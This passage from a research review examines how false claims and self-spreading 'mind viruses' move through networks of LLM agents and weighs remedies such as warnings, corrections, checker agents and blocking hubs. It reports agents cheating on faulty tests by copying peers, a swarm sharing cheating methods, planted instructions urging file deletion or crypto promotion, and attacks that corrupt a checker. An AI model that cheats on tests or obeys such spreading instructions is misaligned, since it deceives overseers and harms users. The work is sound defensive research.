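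The resulting error can be large enough to matter. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) describes a study of 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network that separated influence from similarity by comparing matched users. It found that earlier methods had overestimated how much friends influenced people to adopt a mobile app.

Confounding can also distort estimates of literacy. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that simple imitation can make people's lasting traits correlate with their choices even when the traits don't affect those choices. If agents on one model mostly talk to each other and a false claim happens to start among them, that model will have more contaminated agents than others. The model could then look less literate only because its agents were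 closer to the seed.

Agents that share a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives the same false answers to 10% of questions without any contact between agents. Two linked agents running that model will both get those questions wrong, and a log of their answers may look as if one persuaded the other. Comparing the log with baseline answers, which each agent gives without contact, shows which errors they already shared.

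Agents may also choose what they are exposed to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that exchanged ways of cheating on a task through a message board. The evidence suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Agents that read it were probably more receptive to cheating from the start, so comparing them with agents that never found it would exaggerate the effect of reading it.

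Researchers who run their own agents can do something that isn't possible with people: save an agent's complete state just before it sees a claim, make copies, and send the claim to some copies and an unrelated message to the others. The copies have the same model, memory and neighbours, so any consistent difference between the two groups' answers comes from the claim. This measures only how one agent responds, and measuring how the claim would then spread still requires repeated runs of the whole network.

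When there is only one outbreak to study, the order of adoption gives some evidence of whether the contagion is simple or complex. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (2020) notes that the most central individuals may adopt late in a complex contagion, but tend to adopt early in a simple one because they have more possible senders. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) presents a tool that classifies a single outbreak from the correlations that each kind of spread produces. But *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) warns that methods that fit an assumed process can fail if the real process is different. The 2024 paper also includes spontaneous adoption as a third possibility, which matters for agents that can invent the same error independently.

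### What four experiments randomised

An early experiment separated the effect of connections from that of private information. In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) trained ten small neural networks, not language models, to judge whether a claim was true. Each agent received a private clue and saw whether its neighbours endorsed the claim. The researchers then biased one agent's clue towards the wrong answer and measured how much the group's accuracy fell.

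In a star network, the attack lowered average accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the target, and attacking the hub did the most damage. In a network where links were less concentrated, the drop was 7 to 20 points. Attacks on agents with weak clues did about twice as much damage as attacks on random agents.

Aymanns and colleagues drew the clues at random, so well-connected agents did not have systematically better or worse ones. They also attacked every position in turn. However, each agent had learned its strategy in its own position, so the experiment can't show whether a well-connected agent is a damaging target because of its links alone or partly because of what it learned there. The results measure how much attacking one agent harms the group, not that agent's own risk.

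In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026) randomised the agents' personalities but gave every agent five neighbours. They assigned one of 32 personality profiles to each of 128 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and spread real news reports about protests and attacks in the Philippines among them. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew a new network, assigned the profiles at random, and chose the seed by drawing agents at random until one was willing to share the report.

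The researchers fitted two models to the results. A logistic model adds a score for an agent's personality to a score for the type of event, then converts the total into a probability of sharing. In a simplified version, an agent with low scores on all five personality traits has a 4% probability of sharing a peaceful event. If only its openness is changed to high, the probability rises to 99%. Because the researchers assigned personalities at random, this difference is good evidence that the prompt changed the agents' behaviour. The logistic model has no term for earlier exposures, so it can't be used to test for reinforcement.

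The other model describes the population with equations like those used for epidemics. It divides agents into a reluctant group and a willing group, with transmission rates of 0.013 and 0.285 per link. Its predictions of the share of agents that had passed on the news were typically off by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 for the logistic model. But the equations always multiply the transmission rate by the number of neighbours. For the willing group, five neighbours and a rate of 0.285 give the same curve as ten neighbours and a rate of 0.143. A model can therefore fit the curve closely without separating the effect of connections from that of willingness to share. To separate them, Tian and colleagues would have had to vary the number of neighbours.

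*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tried to separate direct persuasion from relayed persuasion. One or two persuaders argued about policy statements in networks of 18 to 42 agents, which were linked in the same patterns as real Twitter users. The researchers ran every combination of four language models, five networks, 55 statements and one or two persuaders twice, for 4,400 runs in total. After every round, they measured each agent's agreement with the statement on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used a regression to estimate how much an agent's agreement changed with each post it saw from a persuader, and with each post from another agent passing on the persuader's position.

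When two persuaders took opposite sides, each direct exposure to the persuader in favour was associated with a rise in agreement of 0.003 to 0.006, depending on the model, and each direct exposure to the opponent with a fall of 0.004 to 0.007. These effects are small, but agents saw about 50 direct posts from each side over ten rounds. Relayed posts usually had much weaker effects. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a relayed post from the opposing side had about the same effect as a direct one.

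The experiment did not assign exposures at random. Agents affected what they saw next by following accounts and replying to posts, so an agent already changing its mind might also have sought out more posts supporting its new view. The direct effects remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous belief. The relayed effects were less stable, and some disappeared under certain controls. The simulation allowed a more convincing test, because posts from accounts that an agent didn't follow had a 30% chance of being eligible for its feed. Comparing agents that saw such a post by chance with those that missed it would remove much of the confounding.

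With only one persuader, the regression found almost no effect of either kind of exposure, even though many agents moved towards the persuader's position. One possible reason is that agents changed their minds early and then kept seeing the same arguments. Those later exposures would have had little effect, pulling the average effect per post towards zero.

The experiment also tied agents' starting beliefs to their connections. With one persuader, agents closer to the persuader agreed with it more at the start. This makes the results on density hard to interpret. In the densest network, 22% to 52% of agents moved noticeably towards a lone persuader, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. The paper suggests that messages from other agents drowned out the persuader. But nearly all agents in the densest network already agreed with the persuader, so they also had less room to move. Assigning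 starting beliefs at random would show which explanation is right.

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and each could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

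That comparison is not randomised. Vaid varied whether the networks were clustered and whether the honest agents posted warnings, but did not choose which ordinary agents would have cheating neighbours as the behaviour spread. This matters because most of the early cheating in networks without warnings must have had a source other than the planted cheater. In those networks, 11% of the 191 ordinary agents, or about 21, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test led 14% of agents to cheat, compared with none of those with an empty record. Cheating also depended on the task, since no agent cheated on a second problem.

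The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are better evidence that exposure itself causes cheating. In one, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the record showed a teammate's unlabelled cheat. In another, only 4 of 68 cheated when the record was empty. The network experiment can't show whether having more neighbours increases the risk, because every agent had six, and it can't compare models, because it used only one.

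The experiment offers a weak test of reinforcement. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, the opposite of what Banerjee and Moghaddas found for weather forecasts. This would be expected if a single cheat is usually enough to spread the behavior, but the experiment had too few networks to rule out chance.

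## Lowering contamination and checking that it worked

Remedies can act on the same factors that affect how a false claim spreads. Warnings and fact-checks improve an agent's judgement, cutting links between agents removes routes for the claim, and limits on resending slow it down. Corrections come after agents have accepted the claim.

Yu and colleagues tested four remedies using their 540 false claims and six fully linked agents running Qwen3-8B. The fabricator stopped after round 4 in every condition. The table shows acceptance among the other five agents at round 10.

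| Remedy | In place from | Agents that accepted | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder in the prompt | The start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on real web pages | The start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | Round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | Round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The later remedies worked better, but this doesn't show that correction is more effective than prevention. Both later remedies addressed the specific claim, while the reminder and the labels were general. A correction that named the claim and was given at the start might have worked better than any of the four.

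The labels had little chance of working. They marked real background pages as official, so agents learned which pages to trust, but the researchers had already checked that none of those pages mentioned the invented item.

### Two warnings with very different results

Papadopoulos and colleagues got a far better result from a short warning than Yu and colleagues did. They added a paragraph about mind viruses, or "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", to the file that loads automatically into an agent's instructions. Agents with this warning were almost completely immune to four ideas that each called for an action, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the idea from its file.

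The warning also worked against new versions of the ideas that the researchers evolved to defeat it. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (2026), in *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒”* (roughly, "Anthropic experiment spreads 'mind viruses' between agents"), reports that the researchers tested more than 150 versions and none spread beyond one round. According to the same article, without the warning the ideas infected an average of 43% to 61% of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in each round.

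One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can recognise a mind virus by its form. A message containing a request to copy it and pass it on is easy to spot, whether or not its content is true. A false report of a new wristband looks just like a true one, so a reminder to think independently doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

The reminder to "assess information from other sources before relying on it" may also have directed agents to bad evidence, because many of those sources repeated the claim. A later test suggests that more searching doesn't help much in a contaminated web. When Qwen3-32B agents ran a new search before making recommendations, the share of answers that included the invented item fell only from 75.8% to 72.6%.

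The virus study also counted an agent as infected only if it carried out the action and saved the instructions for spreading it, whereas Yu and colleagues counted any stated acceptance. An agent that believed part of a virus's message but refused to pass it on would count as clean in the virus study and might count as contaminated in the other. Some models may also refuse readily, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the instructions from its own file without having been given any warning.

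Differences between the models could explain some of the gap too, because a small model like Qwen3-8B may make less use of a warning.

A third experiment favours specific warnings. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents, none instructed to deceive, debate questions after some or all of them had read a false passage. The researchers tested three models on commonsense, moral and factual questions, and in some runs added a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable.

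When all three agents had read the false passage and the group voted, the warning sentence raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 percentage points. When the passage was true or there was no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The warning therefore does not seem to have worked just by making agents reject everything, although a small loss could have gone undetected with 98 to 148 questions per type.

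The results of the three studies fit the idea that a warning works better when it identifies what to distrust, but the studies used different models and outcomes, so they can't establish it. A direct test would try the general reminder and the virus warning separately on the same model, against both mind viruses and ordinary false claims. If specificity matters, the virus warning should do little against a false claim about a product launch. If the general reminder also stopped mind viruses, the difference in results would come from the kind of message being spread.

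A more specific protection is to give agents relevant facts in advance. Banerjee and Moghaddas told agents about road conditions before asking whether they accepted a forecast of the next day's commute. Agents that knew about gridlock needed more endorsements to accept a forecast of a short commute and fewer to accept a forecast of a long one. This protects an agent only if the facts are right, because a false report of gridlock would make a false forecast of a long commute easier to accept.

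### Checking claims and choosing a checker

An outside check can give an agent evidence it lacks. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* compared three defences in a system of six agents answering 1,317 questions over five rounds. The system split each answer into separate claims and measured how many were false or unsupported.

| Defence | False or unsupported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
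| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Excluding unreliable agents | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable agents | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Checking claims against outside evidence | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

Checking was the best single defence, but it makes the checker a target. Of the three attacks tested, corrupting the checker did the most damage. In an undefended system, it raised the share of false or unsupported claims to 14.5%, compared with 12.8% when one agent planted false claims and 9.4% when two agents coordinated.

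Adding another agent as a checker doesn't always help. Becker and colleagues had a verifier list unsupported claims just before the vote. This changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never improved accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 and 8 points. The verifier reported only after the other agents had stated their answers, which may have been too late. A checker should therefore have evidence the group lacks and report before agents commit to an answer.

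### Cutting links and blocking hubs

A more drastic option is to stop some agents from sending messages. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) describes a method that predicts which agents are most likely to spread errors and cuts their outgoing links. These agents can still receive messages, so the method limits the damage they do to others but doesn't lower their own risk of contamination.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a fully linked team with one where the infected agent could message only one teammate, which was linked to the rest. The ideas spread much less in the second team because that teammate usually failed to pass them on. However, the researchers had evolved these ideas in the fully linked team, so ideas evolved in the second team might have spread better there.

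Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) tested blocking on a larger scale in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*. About 300 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo played social-media users with different personalities. The best-connected agent received a fake political story. Over seven simulated days, each agent that received the story decided whether to share it with its contacts.

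The researchers compared three networks with similar average numbers of links: a random one, a scale-free one with a few large hubs, and one made of tight clusters joined by a few agents. They tried three remedies:

- *Comments*: agents had to give their opinion of the story when they shared it.
- *Accuracy notice*: once 10% of agents had received the story, agents learned that it was false before deciding whether to share it.
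- *Blocking*: at the same 10% point, the researchers blocked influential agents, chosen from the top 20% by number of connections among those with high openness or extraversion.

Asking for comments made no significant difference in any network. Some agents shared the story because they wanted to discuss it, and asked their friends whether it was accurate. Blocking reduced sharing in all three networks. The accuracy notice reduced it in the random and clustered networks but not significantly in the scale-free one, although fewer agents received the story there.

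Some of the benefit of blocking is automatic, because a blocked agent can't share anything. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen agents would show how much of that benefit comes from targeting hubs. Blocking would also stop true news, which the simulations did not include. The simulations measured sharing, so an agent that believed the story but didn't share it would count as a success.

Excluding too many agents can make a group less accurate. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a stricter rule raised the average number of excluded agents from 1.2 to 1.9 out of six. The share of false or unsupported claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%.

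### The accuracy a network loses with its links

The earlier example from Niu and colleagues illustrates this trade-off. It has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time on its own. An agent compares its answer with one from each neighbour and follows the majority. If errors are independent, having more neighbours makes the agent more accurate.

A false claim also spreads more easily when agents have more neighbours. In the example, a contaminated agent sends the claim an average of 0.12 times over each link before it is corrected. If every agent has k neighbours, the reproduction number is R = q × 0.12 × k, where q is the adoption probability.

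| Neighbours | Majority is right | R if q = 1/6 | R if q = 1/3 | R if q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

Reaching 90% accuracy requires at least 16 neighbours. At q = 1/6, 16 or more neighbours is safe, because R stays below 1 even when all 32 agents are linked. The range of 16 to 24 neighbours given earlier applies at q = 1/3.

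At q = 2/3, no network is both accurate enough and safe. Rearranging the links can't help, because if every agent has at least 16 neighbours, the spectral radius is at least 16 and R is at least 1.28. The best safe option in the table gives each agent 12 neighbours and is right 87% of the time. To keep 16 neighbours, the operator would have to improve literacy enough to bring q below 0.52, or cut the time taken to correct contaminated agents by slightly more than a fifth.

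The table probably overstates the value of links. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, so another neighbour adds less accuracy than an independent opinion would, but the false claim can still spread through the extra link.

### Slowing the claim

Evidence for slowing a claim's spread comes more from models than from experiments. A delay, which makes each message arrive later, differs from a limit, which reduces the number of messages.

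Delaying a claim means it doubles fewer times before a correction arrives. Delaying the correction in proportion would cancel this benefit, so corrections need a faster route. A delay alone doesn't lower R, so without a correction the claim would still spread.

A limit on resending lowers R by reducing b, the total number of exposures each contaminated agent causes. As explained earlier, R = qb, so with q = 2/3, reducing b from 1.8 to 1.4 lowers R from 1.2 to 0.93. Ideally, the limit would apply only to the suspect claim, because a limit on all messages would also restrict corrections and useful answers.

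Papadopoulos and colleagues accidentally found something similar to a limit. Agents with coding tasks spread ideas less than idle ones, mainly because infected agents focused on their project files and failed to pass the idea on. The tasks didn't reduce the infection in those agents.

### Outvoting contaminated agents

A group can reach the right answer while some members remain contaminated. Becker and colleagues compared two ways for a group to decide. In voting, the agents gave their final answers and chose between them anonymously. In what the paper calls consensus, the last speaker's final answer became the group's answer.

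When one of three agents had read the false passage, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on moral questions and, for one model, on commonsense questions. Much of this advantage came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so decided the answer. When all three agents had read the passage, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points better. In five-agent debates on commonsense questions, consensus was about as accurate as voting or better at every mix of informed and misinformed agents, including when only a minority were misinformed.

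To test whether discussion itself helped, the researchers also took the majority of three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of copies reading the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this majority vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misinformed agents, debate could be up to 24 points better under voting.

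The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke, not because it was unusually persuasive. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted another dissenter's. In the five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, so a correct group answer is poor evidence that a remedy has reduced contamination.

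### Why removing a claim is harder than preventing it

Stopping the source does little to reduce acceptance once agents support the claim themselves. Five rounds after Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of where it had been, at every level of plausibility and for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's acceptance of even impossible claims fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Leaving the fabricator active would have raised acceptance by at most 2.6 points.

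The fabricator's articles stayed online, agents kept their memories, and agents that accepted the claim kept publishing. Any of these could have sustained the claim. Researchers could separate their effects by deleting the fabricator's articles in some runs, clearing the agents' memories in others, and doing both in a third set.

Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment with permanent believers produced a similar effect without articles or memories. In a network of 30 agents with a few hubs, they raised the share of agents that permanently believed a temperature forecast from 0% to 40% in steps, then lowered it back to 0%. At each level, clean agents could adopt the forecast and ordinary believers could abandon it.

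The study had to measure how readily agents abandon a belief separately from how readily they adopt one. A language model playing a believer was told how many of its ten peers still accepted the forecast, then answered MAINTAIN or ABANDON. The forecast needed many permanent believers to take hold, but everyone still believed it after all the permanent believers were gone.

This is called *hysteresis*, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. Suppose an agent adopts a claim when five of its ten peers believe it, but gives it up only when fewer than two do. If three peers believe it, the agent stays as it was, whether clean or contaminated. Returning to the original level of support therefore doesn't undo the spread.

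The effect was strongest for implausible forecasts. The researchers measured it as the area between the upward and downward curves, which was 0.067 for a plausible temperature and 0.252 for an implausible one. Agents resisted adopting the implausible forecast, but once they all held it, they resisted dropping it almost as much. With Mistral-7B, the area was similar for the implausible forecast, at 0.248, but zero for the plausible one, because the group accepted that one almost immediately.

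The experiment removed pressure without giving agents any evidence against the forecast, so it can't show how well a correction would work. The prompt also began with the statement that the agents currently believed the forecast, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent with that belief.

Access to the truth is often not enough to make agents choose it either. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, one witness gave a false account of an event and another gave a true one. Of the agents that started with only the true account, 83% had also received the false one by the next round, while 38% of those that started with only the false account had received the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents that had both accounts voted for the truth.

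These results help explain why a correction sent to everyone worked so much better than a refuting article. An agent corrected alone still has contaminated neighbours and may accept the claim again, while correcting every agent at once also changes what their neighbours tell them.

The article may have been hard to find. By the time it appeared, as many as 30 articles could already have supported the claim, and a search showed only three results. Because every agent searched for the same sentence, the article would usually have reached all of them or none. This fits the results, in which all five agents still accepted 53.0% of the claims and, on average, only about 9% of agents accepted each of the others.

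### Checking that a remedy worked

A lower count of contaminated agents isn't enough to accept a remedy. The researcher should run treated and untreated networks side by side, then make four further checks.

*Agents should still accept true claims.* Suppose a remedy cuts acceptance of false claims from 60% to 20%, but also cuts acceptance of true claims from 90% to 50%. Contamination has fallen by two-thirds, but d′ has also fallen, from 1.0 to 0.8, so agents have become more sceptical and slightly less literate. Yu and colleagues tested only false claims. Their correction notice might have persuaded agents to reject a true claim just as easily. If so, anyone able to send such notices could use them to spread falsehoods. Researchers should therefore also test notices that wrongly call a true claim false.

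*Private answers should improve as well as public ones.* Yu and colleagues measured acceptance by a stance that agents also showed to their neighbours. Their correction told agents not to treat or share the claim as established fact, so some agents may have stopped endorsing it without changing their minds. Asking each agent privately, in more than one wording, would reveal this, as would repeating the recommendation task to see whether the invented item still appears.

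*The remedy should work on new claims.* A prompt that researchers adjusted until it stopped 50 claims may fail on the next 50. Papadopoulos and colleagues set a harder test by evolving new attacks against their warning. A similar test for factual claims would tell the fabricator about the remedy, so it could imitate an official label or a correction notice.

*Observation should continue after the remedy ends.* Yu and colleagues followed agents for five rounds after the correction. Their agents rewrote their memories every round, so a correction could still be lost after that. If agents lost corrections at a rate of 0.1 per round, 61% would still have one after five rounds and 37% after ten. The researcher should remove the warning or stop the notices, keep asking agents about the claim for at least as many rounds as the remedy lasted, and then introduce the claim again from a new seed.
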